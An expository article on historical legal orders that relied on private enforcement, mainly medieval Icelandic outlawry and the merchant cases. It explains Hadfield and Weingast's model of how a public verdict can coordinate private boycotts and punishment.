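# Historical legal orders enforced by private parties without a central police

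## Enforcing rules when no police force exists

From about 930 to 1264, Iceland had courts, a legislature and a detailed body of law, but no king and no police. Its only public official, the lawspeaker, had no executive powers. A court could declare a man a full outlaw, which meant that anyone could kill him and that helping him was an offence, but it had nobody to send after him. Gogłoza (2018) explains in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* that whoever won the case had to enforce the verdict, and could make an arrangement with someone else, or pay them, to do it.

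Scholars who ask whether a community can enforce rules without a central police force most often cite four historical cases: Iceland, classical Athens, the Maghribi traders and the law merchant. The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who did business around the Muslim Mediterranean. The law merchant was a body of rules and courts that supposedly governed dealings between medieval European merchants, above all at the fairs of Champagne in what is now north-eastern France. In the standard account of each case, a court, an assembly or a group of merchants declared who had done wrong, and private people carried out most of the punishment. Historians contest parts of all four accounts.

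### Judging and punishing as separate jobs

A modern state makes rules, judges cases and imposes penalties, so the three can seem like one activity. Aid agencies building legal systems in poor countries tend to plan for all three together. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast's review of how the social sciences treat law, quotes a typical list of what such agencies think a country needs: settled and publicly known laws, a trained judiciary, and a force such as police or bailiffs to carry out judgments.

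Iceland had a lawmaking body and courts but no police force. Its Law Council of 48 chieftains, two bishops and the lawspeaker made the law. The chieftains picked panels of 36 men from among their followers to judge cases. According to *Adjudication of Disputes in the Icelandic Commonwealth* (Gogłoza, 2020), these panels decided only whether the accused was guilty. The law fixed the penalty for each offence, so the accuser had to name the right one when bringing the case. After a conviction, the accuser also had to enforce the penalty.

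Iceland's lack of a lasting executive body was probably deliberate. Byock (2021) argues in *Viking Age Iceland* that the farmers who settled the island avoided creating one, and so kept the power to coerce for themselves and away from would-be lords. Byock also warns against simply calling Iceland stateless, since it had a national legislature and a countrywide court system, both of which are parts of a state.

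Miller (1986) points out in *Dreams, Prophecy and Sorcery* that Iceland had no state agency to look for hidden offenders and that its legal system depended on wrongdoers announcing what they had done, or at least doing it openly. The law pushed them to do so, more strictly than a community with detectives would need to. Under the rules that Gogłoza reconstructs from the lawbooks, a killer had to report the death at a nearby house within twelve hours. One who failed to do so counted as a murderer and lost the right to plead self-defence.

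This section uses separate terms for judging and punishing. A public classification is a declaration, open to everyone concerned, that an act or person is or is not in the wrong. A private sanction is a penalty imposed by ordinary people rather than officials. An Icelandic court made a public classification when it declared a killer an outlaw, and the victim's brother imposed a private sanction if he then killed the outlaw. Private sanctions also include much milder penalties, such as the seizure of a debtor's sheep or a boycott, in which several people refuse to deal with someone they judge to have done wrong.

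Hadfield and Weingast define a legal order by how it classifies acts as wrong or acceptable. Every community disapproves of some behaviour, and its members may shun a person who offends. Hadfield and Weingast call this a normative social order. They call it a legal order only if an identifiable person or organisation states which acts are wrong, and does so in a way that is, among other qualities, public, clear and stable. The definition does not depend on how penalties are imposed. They took the word "classification" from machine learning, where a spam filter, for instance, labels each incoming email as spam or not spam.

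Economic historians use a different pair of terms, which distinguish institutions by who backs them. A private-order institution is a body or practice that settles disputes or enforces agreements without relying on a ruler or state, such as a merchants' arbitration panel. A public-order institution is a court, official or other body that acts with the authority of a ruler, city or state. The two pairs of terms do not match exactly. If a count's court at a fair rules against a merchant, and the other merchants then refuse to trade with him, a public-order institution has made the classification but the sanction is private. Iceland is hard to place because its courts applied a national law without a ruler to back them.

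The difference matters most for the two merchant cases. In *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, Ogilvie and Carus (2014) survey the historical evidence and conclude that private-order institutions have not substituted for public-order ones in making markets work. If they are right, medieval merchants may well have shunned cheats, but they could also go to a ruler's court, and shunning alone cannot explain why trade flourished.

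### Three difficulties of private enforcement

Leaving punishment to private people creates problems that are mostly hidden where a police force exists. One is that people disagree about what counts as wrong. Suppose a merchant sends cloth to an agent in a distant port, and the agent sells it for half the expected price. The merchant suspects theft, but the agent says that three other ships had just arrived with the same cloth. Other merchants may believe either man, and if half of them shun the agent while the rest keep hiring him, he has little to fear. Such disputes can arise without any dishonesty. Hadfield and Weingast stress that reasonable people can differ over whether a contract was valid or what exactly the seller had promised to do.

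Punishers also face losses and risks. A merchant who refuses to deal with a cheat gives up the profit from future deals, and a farmer who goes after an outlaw may be killed. Punishment deters others from doing wrong, which benefits the whole community, including those who took no part. Each person therefore has a reason to let somebody else do it. In laboratory experiments many people do pay to punish unfair behaviour, and some scholars explain obedience to law by a natural taste for fairness. Hadfield and Weingast object that this explanation assumes the taste, when its origin is what needs explaining.

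The remaining difficulty is that one person's refusal to deal may hurt the wrongdoer too little. A seller might have ten regular customers, each worth one silver coin of profit a season, and be able to gain five coins by cheating one of them. If only the victim stays away, for one season, the seller loses one coin and comes out four ahead. The victim would have to stay away for five seasons just to cancel the gain, and go without the goods all that time. If all ten customers stay away for one season, the seller loses ten coins and ends up five worse off than if he had been honest.

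A penalty of this kind, which works only if many people impose it on the same wrongdoer, is a collective punishment, though in everyday speech the phrase often means punishing a whole group for what one member did. Relying on it makes the other difficulties worse. Nine of the ten customers have suffered no harm and must give up a season's purchases for the sake of the tenth. A customer who boycotts alone gives up those purchases and changes nothing, so each will want some assurance that the others will join before acting. They can hardly give one another that assurance while they disagree about whether the seller cheated. Hadfield and Weingast use a formal model to work out their proposed solution, a public verdict that everyone knows everyone else is following.

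Outlawry depends less on numbers, since a single determined enemy can kill an outlaw. But it demands more of the punisher and puts him in more danger, and a weak victim facing a strong offender may be unable to act. Icelandic law let such a victim transfer the case to someone more powerful. Gogłoza notes that in the surviving stories the stronger party almost always dictated the terms.

### The four cases compared

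The table gives the standard account of each case. Historians reject or heavily qualify the entries marked "disputed".

| Case and place | Dates | Who classified | Who punished | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval Iceland | c. 930–1264 | Assembly courts, whose members the chieftains picked | The winning party, with allies or hired help (how reliably is disputed) | Fines and outlawry |
| Classical Athens | 5th and 4th centuries BC | Large juries of citizens | Winning litigants and other citizens, alongside some city officials (the balance is disputed) | Fines, loss of citizen rights, exile, death |
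| Maghribi traders, Muslim Mediterranean | Mainly the 11th century | The traders themselves, by sharing news in letters (disputed) | Other traders in the group, including those the cheat had not harmed (disputed) | Boycott (disputed) |
| Law merchant and Champagne fairs, western Europe | Mainly the 12th and 13th centuries | Private judges applying merchants' own rules (disputed) | Other merchants (disputed) | Loss of future trade (disputed) |

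Most of the disputes are about the merchants. Nobody doubts that Icelandic and Athenian courts existed and gave verdicts, so the arguments there concern what happened after the verdict. For example, Hadfield and Weingast write that Athens had no specialised enforcement agency, but the city had officials who held prisoners and saw to executions. For the merchants, scholars dispute whether the central mechanism operated as described. The economist Avner Greif described the Maghribi traders as relying on a multilateral reputation mechanism, in which people who were not cheated also refuse to deal with a cheater. The Champagne fairs feature in this literature largely because a 1990 article by Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast used them to illustrate a theoretical model of a private judge with no power to coerce anyone. Records from the fairs are needed to establish that merchants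 relied on such an arrangement, since a model can show only that it is possible.

The Maghribi case also differs from the rest in having no obvious court. If the traders simply wrote to one another about who had behaved badly, they punished wrongdoers privately and collectively but classified conduct informally. Under Hadfield and Weingast's definition, this looks closer to a social norm than to a legal order.

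In Iceland, "private people" meant mainly the householders with full political rights. They numbered 4,560 at the start of the twelfth century, according to a medieval chronicle that Gogłoza cites, in a population of perhaps 60,000. Because each headed a household, more people than this had some link to the assemblies, but servants and slaves had little or no say in them. Athenian juries also excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners.

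### Why economists and legal scholars took the cases up

Hadfield and Weingast (2011) complain in *Collective Punishment* that most social scientists assume law requires a central authority able to coerce people who break the rules. The assumption is old. The sociologist Max Weber held that law differs from mere convention because a specially empowered group of people enforces it. Sceptics about international law similarly argue that there is no real law between states because there is no world government. Even scholars who study cooperation without the state often keep this definition. Robert Ellickson found that ranchers in Shasta County, California, settled their disputes by neighbourly norms, and he described this as order without law because by "law" he meant rules that a government enforces.

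By that standard medieval Iceland had no law, even though, as Gogłoza mentions, Icelanders called their political community "our law". Other definitions are broader. The anthropologist E. Adamson Hoebel counted a norm as legal if someone with a socially recognised privilege of using force would respond to a breach with force. That person could be a private avenger holding a verdict of outlawry. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought a legal system needs institutions that apply norms, such as courts, but not institutions that enforce them.

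If law needs a central enforcer, a country with a weak or corrupt government has to fix its government before it can have law. Hadfield and Weingast blame this way of thinking for part of the disappointing record of foreign aid for legal reform. *Law without the State* (2012) returns to Iceland, the medieval merchants and gold-rush California to show how legal institutions might coordinate punishment by ordinary people. Long-distance trade in Europe grew rapidly between roughly the eleventh and fourteenth centuries, when political units were small and fragmented. Masten and Prufer (2014) describe how economic historians trying to explain what held merchants to their bargains became interested in institutions that enforce themselves.

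Some readers also had political reasons. The economist David Friedman published a study of Iceland in 1979 as part of a technical debate about whether private parties could enforce criminal law. Ten years later, a shortened version appeared in the second edition of his book *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for privatising the essential functions of the state. Iceland became a favourite example among free-market anarchists. Communal anarchists then claimed Iceland as a society of self-governing villages. Gogłoza finds both pictures anachronistic. Most Icelanders lived on scattered farms rather than in villages, and only a minority had the free choice of chieftain that the free-market writers admire.

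Whether these orders worked as the well-known accounts describe is a separate question from why they worked or failed. The evidence that they worked that way is thinner than those accounts suggest. Scholars reconstruct Icelandic court procedure from a lawbook that survives in two manuscripts from about 1260 to 1280, the very end of the period and just after it, and some researchers suspect that parts of it record what its editors wanted the law to be. As for causes, a community can be fairly peaceful and leave punishment to private people without the private punishment causing the peace. Kinship, powerful patrons or a nearby ruler's court may have kept much of the order.

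## How a public verdict can coordinate private punishment

A court that cannot punish anyone can still influence how people punish one another, because each person can use its verdict to predict what the others are likely to do. Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, modeled this idea mathematically with two buyers, one seller and nobody able to enforce a penalty. They showed that the buyers can deter the seller from cheating if a third party publicly classifies deliveries as wrongful or not. Truth on the Market's *What is Law?*, a short summary on a law-and-economics site, calls the result an existence proof, meaning it shows only that such an order is possible.

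The conditions and strategies described here come from an earlier draft, Hadfield and Weingast's *What is Law?* (2011), in which one buyer acts before the other. This makes the risk of going first easier to see.

### The buyers' private standards and the public one

In each period, buyers A and B each pay the seller a price P in advance for a good worth V to them. The seller must then spend c to deliver it as promised. Sometimes the seller can save c by cutting corners with a buyer, who then receives something worthless. The same structure fits other relationships. Hadfield and Weingast mention serfs, who work the land before they know how much of the harvest the landlord will take.

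Each buyer has a private standard for what counts as cheating. Most people accept delivery within ten days, but a manufacturer who keeps almost no stock may need the goods on the exact day. Other people cannot work out this standard with reasonable effort, and it can change as the buyer's business changes. One buyer therefore cannot reliably boycott a seller on another's behalf, and the seller cannot reliably avoid violating a buyer's standard.

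A third party can coordinate private punishment by offering a public standard that anyone can consult. Hadfield and Weingast's examples include English common law, village elders, rabbinical teachings and the Archbishop of Hamburg. The third party cannot enforce its classifications. Buyers cannot meet to agree on a boycott, so each decides alone whether to keep buying.

### Why one boycotter is not enough

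Cheating one buyer saves the seller c today. If that buyer stays away next period, the seller loses the profit on one sale, P − c. Future profit counts for less than present profit, so the model multiplies it by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a coin next period is worth nine-tenths of a coin today.

A lone boycott thus costs the seller δ(P − c). Cheating pays if c is greater than this, which rearranges to c > δP/(1 + δ). If both buyers stay away, the seller loses 2δ(P − c), and cheating stops paying if c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ). Hadfield and Weingast assume that the seller's cost lies between the two limits:

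δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ)

If the price is 10 coins, the discount factor is 0.9 and the cost is 5.5, the cost falls between the limits of about 4.74 and 6.43. The table shows what the seller earns over two periods.

| What happens | Profit this period | Next period's profit, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller treats both buyers honestly | 9 | 8.1 | 17.1 |
| Seller cheats one buyer, who boycotts alone | 14.5 | 4.05 | 18.55 |
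| Seller cheats one buyer, and both boycott | 14.5 | 0 | 14.5 |

The seller gains 1.45 coins by cheating if only one buyer responds and loses 2.6 if both do.

These results depend on boycotts lasting a single period. In this example, if a lone buyer stayed away for two periods, the seller would lose about 7.7 coins, more than the 5.5 saved, so the buyer could deter the seller alone. The model is useful for wrongs that one victim cannot deter, because the gain is too large or the victim cannot stay away for long.

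### Why a buyer joins a boycott over someone else's loss

Suppose the seller has cheated A. Buyer B has lost nothing, does not care what happens to A, and would lose a period's profit by boycotting the seller. B cannot recover A's money but can change what the seller expects to happen after cheating again.

Buyer A boycotts the seller in periods 1 and 2 and announces the public standard that the seller has broken. Buyer B sees this in period 1 and joins the boycott in period 2. From period 3 onwards, everyone expects both buyers to boycott after any delivery that is wrongful under the standard, so the seller stops making such deliveries. B joins because this protects B as well as A.

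The buyers have a similar reason to keep boycotting if the seller ever cheats again. Because their needs change, neither can be sure that the other still finds the standard useful. If the seller cheats A again and B boycotts, B shows that it still supports the standard. If B goes on buying, A and the seller conclude that B has given up on it. A then has no reason to boycott alone, and the seller can cheat either buyer safely. B boycotts, giving up one period's profit, to keep them from drawing that conclusion.

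The seller does not have to be certain that both buyers will respond. In the worked example, honesty is still the better choice as long as the chance that each buyer has abandoned the standard is below about 32%.

This behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing course alone. But the same buyers could be stuck in another equilibrium. If each expects the other to keep buying whatever happens, neither gains from a boycott, and the seller cheats at every opportunity. The draft describes only one way out, A's two-period gamble. Hadfield and Weingast leave the question of how A chooses among the available standards for later work.

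### Why they do not punish people who fail to punish

Game theorists often solve this problem by adding more punishment. The community penalises anyone who keeps trading with a cheat, then anyone who fails to penalise that person, and so on. Milgrom, North and Weingast's model of the law merchant relies on such strategies.

Hadfield and Weingast exclude penalties for buyers who fail to punish a cheating seller, for two reasons. First, there is no clear reason for anyone to carry out these penalties, except that the strategy calls for them. Second, the penalties require everyone to agree on who cheated. If B keeps buying from a seller because the seller's delivery to A looked acceptable to B, A may think B is shirking. Without a shared standard, they cannot agree on whether B deserves a penalty.

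Hadfield and Weingast's own solution is severe in a different way. After a single missed boycott, everyone concludes that the standard has lost its support, and no one boycotts again. Nobody intends this as a penalty, but the prospect of losing all future protection is a strong threat to B. The arrangement is also fragile, because a merchant who missed a boycott when the news arrived late could end it. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that buyers might wait for several failed boycotts before losing faith, but they have not proved that this would work.

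### How closely the public standard must match each buyer's own

B will join only if the public standard prohibits enough of what B objects to. Let r be the share of B's grievances that the standard covers, from 0, where it gives B no protection, to 1, where it prohibits everything B would call cheating.

Suppose the good is worth 15 coins to each buyer and the chance of a wrong is 0.2 per period. With no deterrence, a buyer earns 2 coins a period on average, since 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2. If the standard deterred every wrong, the buyer would earn 5. A standard that recognises a share r of B's grievances is therefore worth 3r coins a period to B.

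Joining the boycott costs B the 2 coins that B would have earned in period 2. The benefit starts in period 3 and continues indefinitely, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth 27r coins in total. B gains if 27r is greater than 2, which requires an overlap of only about 7%. With θ as the chance of a wrong, the general condition is:

r ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ] × [(1 − θ)V − P]/(θV)

A needs more, because A boycotts for two periods, at a cost of 3.8 coins, without knowing whether B will join. Let p be the probability that A gives to B joining. The condition becomes:

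r ≥ (1/p) × [(1 − δ²)/δ²] × [(1 − θ)V − P]/(θV)

If A thinks B is as likely to join a boycott as not, the standard must recognise about 31% of A's grievances for the boycott to be worth starting. If A puts B's chance of joining below about 16%, a boycott would not be worth starting even if the standard matched A's own perfectly. The buyers' patience also matters. With a discount factor of 0.5, A would not start a boycott even if B were certain to join.

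The required overlaps are low because buyers give up profit for a short time and gain permanent protection in return. This works only if the standard stays much the same for years. Legal philosophers usually give a different reason for stable law, which is that people must know the rules in order to obey them. The seller in this model would only need to know the rule when making a delivery, even if it changed in the next period.

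Hadfield and Weingast derive other familiar features of law in the same way, though more loosely. If two courts gave conflicting verdicts, A could not tell whether B had abandoned the standard or followed the other court, so the community needs one recognised authority to settle doubtful cases. That authority must also be independent of the buyers, because B could not predict what A's own private standard would prohibit. Hearings should be open to the parties, so that a buyer with unusual needs can explain them and hope the standard will take them into account.

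### Who is left unprotected

The standard has to appeal to B only because the boycott fails without B. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the standard does not have to cover a third buyer, C, if a boycott by A and B is still enough to deter cheating. If A and B belong to an elite and C is a peasant, for example, a standard that condemned only wrongs against the elite would work just as well.

C gains protection when A and B may need C's help. Suppose the seller might find only two of the three buyers in the market next period, with each pair equally likely. A and B will then sometimes depend on C, so C must receive enough under the standard to be willing to help.

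Hadfield and Weingast also ask whether a ruler with a police force is freer to impose arbitrary rules, because such a ruler doesn't need ordinary people to help punish. Their peasant example weakens this argument for private enforcement. The need for willing punishers protects only the people whose help the authority needs, and poor or weak people are often the least able to hurt a wrongdoer by refusing to deal with them.

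### What happens when the assumptions fail

In the model, everyone sees every delivery, but in long-distance trade often only the two parties know what happened, and others have to rely on a report. Anyone whose report can set off a boycott can also threaten to make one.

Hadfield and Weingast set this problem aside by assuming that if a buyer is content with a delivery, the other buyer never learns of it. A buyer therefore cannot threaten the seller with a boycott over a delivery they did not mind. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption that everyone sees everything. It also removes a serious temptation to make such threats. In the worked example, a boycott by both buyers costs the seller 8.1 coins, and a seller might pay almost that much to have a complaint dropped.

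Barron and Guo (2020), in *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, study what happens when people can make such threats. Their model in effect has an employer hire a long series of workers, one at a time. Only the employer and the current worker see how hard the worker tried and what the employer paid, but the worker can send a message to later workers. If workers who shirk make no threats, these messages support cooperation, because the employer pays knowing that later workers would otherwise refuse to make an effort.

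Cooperation disappears in every equilibrium once each worker can threaten to report the employer unless he pays. An employer who would pay a diligent worker to avoid a bad report would pay an idle one for the same reason. Workers can then collect nearly the same money without working, so none of them works. The employer therefore has no future cooperation to protect and pays nothing. Barron and Guo point to Airbnb, where some hosts changed guests' accommodation at the last minute and wrote scathing reviews of those who complained.

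In the model, checking the accused usually fails because it may show whether the employer paid, but not whether the worker deserved the money. Checking the accuser works better. If later workers act on a complaint only when there is evidence that the complaining worker did the job, working hard strengthens the worker's threat to complain. An ongoing relationship between the two sides can also help. By this reasoning, a court that coordinates boycotts would have to examine the conduct of both the accuser and the accused. Athens penalized some accusers whose prosecutions failed.

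Public classification is also free in the model, but real courts take time and money. In the worked example, if maintaining the court cost each buyer just one coin each period, the overlap that B needs would rise from about 7% to about 41%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every buyer must join the boycott, because this removes the temptation to leave it to others. If sixty of a hundred buyers were enough, each could hope to be among the forty who keep trading. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge this, but reply that a buyer who stays out still loses something because the others lose some faith in the standard. They expect this effect to survive in groups small enough for one person's absence to be noticed. Icelandic outlawry does not fit the assumption, because it needed only one punisher.

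A laboratory experiment gives some evidence that people shirk less when everyone is needed. In *Coordinated and uncoordinated punishment in a team investment game*, Calabuig, Jiménez-Jiménez and colleagues (2024) put 270 students into groups of two investors and one allocator for 15 rounds. If both investors put in 5 units, the allocator received 30 units and decided how much to return to them in equal shares. In most groups, each investor could then pay 5 units to punish the allocator.

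When one investor could punish the allocator by taking 30% of their money and two could take 60%, both investors put money in 16% of the time. When one investor acting alone could take nothing and two could still take 60%, both put money in 25% of the time. Allocators also planned to return more when punishment required both investors, an average of 12.1 units compared with 8.3. Investors needed 10 to break even. They also punished together more often when neither could punish alone.

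The benefits did not last through the punishment stage. Punishing cost the investors money and destroyed the allocator's, and groups that could not punish ended with the highest total earnings. The experiment also did not test the hardest part of Hadfield and Weingast's argument. The allocator always treated both investors alike, so nobody had to punish on behalf of someone else, and no third party gave a verdict.

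A model without an enforcer also cannot show that a community is better off without one. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2018) compares punishment by ordinary people with punishment by specialised enforcers, who also need a reason to take on the burden of punishing. When the enforcers are effective enough, cooperation works best if they alone punish an ordinary wrongdoer, and only once. The case for relying on boycotts is therefore strongest where specialised enforcers are missing or weak.

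## Outlawry in medieval Iceland

Medieval Icelanders held a series of meetings each year to make law, bring lawsuits and hear the outcomes of other people's cases. The largest was the Althing, a national assembly that met for two weeks every June from about 930 on a plain called Thingvellir.

At the Althing, the lawspeaker recited a third of the law from the Law Rock each summer of his three-year term. He also answered legal questions from private people. A new law became void if he left it out of the recital, according to the extracts in *Laws of Early Iceland, Grágás*, a page on the history-teaching site Canadian Mysteries. The surviving lawbooks are called Grágás, or "Grey Goose".

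An Icelandic chieftaincy was private property that the chieftain could sell, share, give away or leave to an heir. It gave him no territory to rule, and it was worth little without followers. Every householder had to attach himself to a chieftain, normally one in his own part of the country. He could switch once a year, and his household switched with him. Followers of rival chieftains often lived on neighbouring farms.

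Iceland had 36 chieftaincies at first and eventually 48. A chieftain who missed the opening of the Althing without a good excuse paid a fine and lost his office. Chieftains also had to bring at least a ninth of their followers, or at least 500 or so of the country's 4,560 householders in total.

Each May, three neighbouring chieftains held a spring assembly together, and each named twelve farmers to a local court of 36 judges, which dealt mainly with offences that carried a fine. Around 965 the Icelanders divided the island into four Quarters, each with its own court at the Althing for appeals and more serious offences. In August the chieftains held autumn meetings at home, where they announced what had happened at the Althing.

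A Quarter Court could reach a verdict only if at least 31 of its 36 judges agreed. Otherwise, one camp of judges convicted the defendant and the other cleared him. The Icelanders added an appeal court, the Fifth Court, to settle such cases. Kerekes and Williamson's *Discovering Law* dates its creation to about 1005. The Fifth Court decided by simple majority, and if its judges split evenly on an appeal, they drew lots.

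### From injury to verdict

Under the rules that Gogłoza reconstructs from Grágás, a farmer badly wounded by a neighbour had until the third sunrise to report the attack to the five nearest householders who had taken no part in it. Until the next Althing opened, he and any companions who had been with him during the fight could also lawfully take revenge on the attacker. Friends who had not seen it had only a day to do so.

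To get a verdict, the farmer had to deliver the summons himself. At least a month before the Althing, he took two witnesses to the attacker's home, or as close to it as he could safely get, and stated the offence, the penalty and the court. A man who had seriously wounded somebody could not attend an assembly, so the attacker had to hand his defence to someone else. If the attacker turned up anyway, he lost every case he had there.

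On the first Friday or Saturday of the Althing, the farmer went to the Law Rock with at least three witnesses, when the lawspeaker and most of the chieftains were present. He announced who had wounded him, how it had happened and what penalty the law set. The claimants then drew lots for the order of the hearings. Either side could object to a judge who was closely related to one of the parties.

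Witnesses repeated the formal words the farmer had spoken when he named them as witnesses, rather than describing the fight in their own words. Leaving out or adding words that mattered to the case was false testimony, which was punished by lesser outlawry, a three-year banishment.

On points that no witness had covered, a panel of neighbours gave its view. For an offence that carried outlawry, the farmer called the nine householders who lived nearest the scene. They decided by majority whether, to their knowledge, the attacker was guilty. The defence could then ask five of them to confirm any circumstances in its favour. A neighbour who failed to attend faced the same penalty as the attacker.

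The judges rarely considered what the attacker had meant to do. Grágás states that "there shall be no accidents", with a few exceptions such as minor injuries in wrestling matches. After one judge had summed up for each side, the court gave its verdict.

### Fines, outlawry and pursuit

Lesser offences carried fines of three, six or twelve marks, which Icelanders could pay in silver or homespun cloth. After a killing, the killer's relatives owed money to the corresponding relatives of the victim, so his father paid the victim's father and his brother paid the victim's brother.

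Outlawry was the more serious penalty. A lesser outlaw lost his property and had to leave Iceland for three years, and if he stayed he became a full outlaw. A full outlaw also lost all his property, and his sentence lasted for life. Anyone could legally kill him, and it was illegal to feed him, shelter him or help him leave the country. An intermediate sentence allowed the outlaw to go abroad but barred him from ever returning.

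A chieftain presided over a separate confiscation court for the outlaw's property. According to Neff (1982), in *Parties to Court Actions in Saga Age Iceland, 930-1030 AD*, the court assessed all the property, seized it and shared it out. An outlaw who stayed out of his enemies' reach could thus still lose his farm if they could muster enough men to take it.

The claimant could enlist relatives, friends or his chieftain to pursue the outlaw. Under Grágás, men who caught an outlaw and meant to execute him could not take him more than a bowshot from where they caught him. They had to cover his corpse well away from farmland and from any water that flowed towards a house.

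People who sheltered a full outlaw risked lesser outlawry. A claimant could take such a case straight to the Fifth Court, and the panel had twelve neighbours instead of nine. A host who had kept an outlaw for more than three days could plead that he had not known of the sentence.

Witnesses who failed to appear also risked lesser outlawry. Without officials, this threat was the main way to make bystanders cooperate. But someone had to sue the absent witness, or the host who sheltered an outlaw, and then enforce that verdict too.

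Many disputes never got this far because the parties settled or went to arbitration. A private settlement could still include outlawry, but the parties normally had to say so when the man facing it formally agreed to settle. Otherwise, his opponent could impose outlawry only together with eleven companions.

### A lawsuit in Egil's Saga

*Egil's Saga* includes a lawsuit against Egil's son, set in the tenth century. The saga is literary evidence, since it was written between about 1220 and 1240, probably by Snorri Sturluson, a descendant of Egil.

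In *Egil's Saga*, Steinar keeps grazing his cattle on land that belongs to Egil's son Thorstein, and Thorstein kills two of the slaves who herd them. Steinar summons him and demands lesser outlawry for each killing. According to the extract in Canadian Mysteries' *Law in "Egil's Saga"*, this was the penalty for killing another man's slaves, unless the killer paid compensation before the third sunrise. Two sentences of lesser outlawry counted as one of full outlawry, so Thorstein could lose his property and the law's protection.

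Egil, now an old man, rides to the assembly with about eighty armed followers. Steinar's father, an old friend of Egil's, takes over his son's claim and lets Egil judge it instead of the court. Egil rules that Thorstein owes nothing for the slaves and that Steinar must give up his farm and leave the district. If Steinar stays, Thorstein may kill him without penalty.

Steinar follows the procedure and apparently has the law on his side, but he ends up under threat. Armed support and an old friendship decide the outcome. Yet Egil goes to the assembly and obtains the right to judge before he drives Steinar out. The storyteller evidently expected his audience to distinguish a public ruling from a plain attack.

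### How a weak victim could get help

A victim without a large following could transfer his claim to someone who had one. The two formally agreed on the terms before at least two witnesses, including whether the new holder could settle out of court. The new holder then took the victim's place in the lawsuit. He could not transfer the claim again unless he fell ill or was injured on the way to the assembly or during it. If he dropped the case through his own fault, he risked lesser outlawry.

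Most people who took over claims were chieftains or prominent farmers who knew the law and could gather supporters. Some wanted the compensation, some wanted an advantage over one of the parties, and some owed the victim a favour. A victim with nothing else to offer could promise to help the claim's new holder in later disputes.

Married women and unmarried women aged 20 or under had to transfer their claims. Widows and unmarried women over 20 kept control of claims for assault and minor injuries, but a man from the household had to speak for them in court. If the victim was a boy under 16, his relatives took over his claim.

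In principle, someone was always entitled to prosecute a killing. The claim passed from the victim to his adult son, then to his father, then to his brothers, and on through a long list of male relatives. If he had none, his chieftain could sue, and if the chieftain did nothing, any free man could.

A victim could also keep the claim and ask his chieftain to back him. Chieftains needed followers to serve as judges and to support them in disputes, and a chieftain who could not keep his followers lost prestige and might have to sell his office. Chieftains also had one firm legal duty to a follower facing a lawsuit. If the follower's opponent summoned him to a court whose judges his own chieftain had no part in choosing, he could ask the chieftain for a veto, which moved the case to a Quarter Court. A chieftain who refused risked lesser outlawry.

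Kerekes and Williamson see this as a competitive market, in which farmers left chieftains who served them badly. That depends on farmers being free to leave, but a tenant whose chieftain owned his farm had good reason to stay. Gogłoza notes that specialists disagree about how many tenants there were. The historian Orri Vésteinsson estimates that 2,500 farms were leased in the twelfth century and regards the tenants as politically free only in a technical sense. Jón Viðar Sigurðsson thinks tenants never made up more than about a quarter of farmers and were fairly independent.

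### Friedman's argument about incentives

David Friedman argued in a 1979 article that transferable claims made private enforcement workable. An Icelandic offender usually owed money to the victim, whereas a modern criminal's fine goes to the state. The claim was therefore worth something, and a victim who could not collect could sell it or give it to someone who could.

A victim with a claim for six marks against a powerful neighbour might have one chance in ten of collecting, so the claim is worth 0.6 marks to him on average. A chieftain might have nine chances in ten and spend one mark gathering supporters, so the claim is worth 4.4 marks to him (0.9 × 6 − 1). Both are better off if the victim sells the chieftain the claim for any price between 0.6 and 4.4 marks.

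The sale also raises the amount the neighbour can expect to pay for the injury from 0.6 marks to 5.4, even if the chieftain's terms leave the victim with almost nothing. Such terms made the system poor at compensating weak victims, but it could still deter attacks on them.

Gogłoza largely accepts this part of the argument. He concludes that virtually no Icelander was completely defenceless and nobody could feel completely immune, because a victim could usually find someone of the offender's standing to take the case. But he also notes that the sagas sometimes show people using violence to make a victim hand over a claim, which could be worth a good deal.

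According to Friedman, a man who lost a case and refused to pay was outlawed. Friends who fought for him were then in the wrong, and his opponents were in the right. Anyone he injured while resisting had a new claim against him. He would therefore gain enemies and lose friends, and most offenders would foresee this and pay. Friedman acknowledged that this works only if power is fairly widely spread. If one chieftain is stronger than any likely alliance against him, nobody will want to buy a claim against his men.

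Private enforcement is also difficult when the offender has no money, because a claim against him looks worthless. Icelandic law partly addressed this through debt slavery. People who could not pay their debts might have to work them off, and courts could sentence offenders to servitude.

Friedman's argument explains why a stranger might take up a victim's case, but it explains less about how a farmer with no stake in the claim would respond to an outlaw seeking shelter in winter.

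### The verdict as a public signal

In the 2013 version of *Law without the State*, Hadfield and Weingast apply their coordination model to Iceland, concentrating on people like that farmer. In their reading, the court's pronouncement lets everyone know at the same time whom they may attack and must not help. The farmer does not have to work out who started the quarrel, and he can expect his neighbours to follow the same verdict.

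One determined enemy could kill an outlaw, but cutting him off from food and shelter took many households, because a single farm that let him in could keep him alive. The coordination model therefore fits the ban on help better than it fits the killing. Friedman's incentives may have led somebody to pursue the outlaw, and Hadfield and Weingast's signal may have helped households act together in refusing him help.

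Much of the procedure supports this reading. The claimant made the accusation at the Law Rock in front of most of the country's chieftains, and people who had stayed at home heard the news at the autumn meetings. The law excused hosts who had not known about the sentence, which also fits this reading, since the ban on helping outlaws could work only if people knew whom it covered.

The rules about divided verdicts also fit this explanation. Two opposite verdicts are useless as a signal because each side's friends can follow the one they prefer. The Fifth Court gave the country a single verdict, and its judges' willingness to draw lots suggests that settling a case could matter more than deciding it correctly.

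The near-unanimity that the Quarter Courts required also makes sense in these terms. According to Kerekes and Williamson, each of the 36 original chieftains named four farmers, who drew lots to decide which of the four courts they would join. A court therefore had on average one judge from each chieftain's following. If no more than five of the 36 judges dissented, followers of most of the country's chieftains had probably agreed to the conviction, including men the outlaw might otherwise have asked for help.

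Icelandic law also had some of the qualities Hadfield and Weingast expect of a legal order. The three-year recital made the law public. A single body, the Law Council, answered the courts' questions about what the law meant. Disregarding intent made verdicts easier to predict, since neighbours could usually tell who had struck a blow more easily than why.

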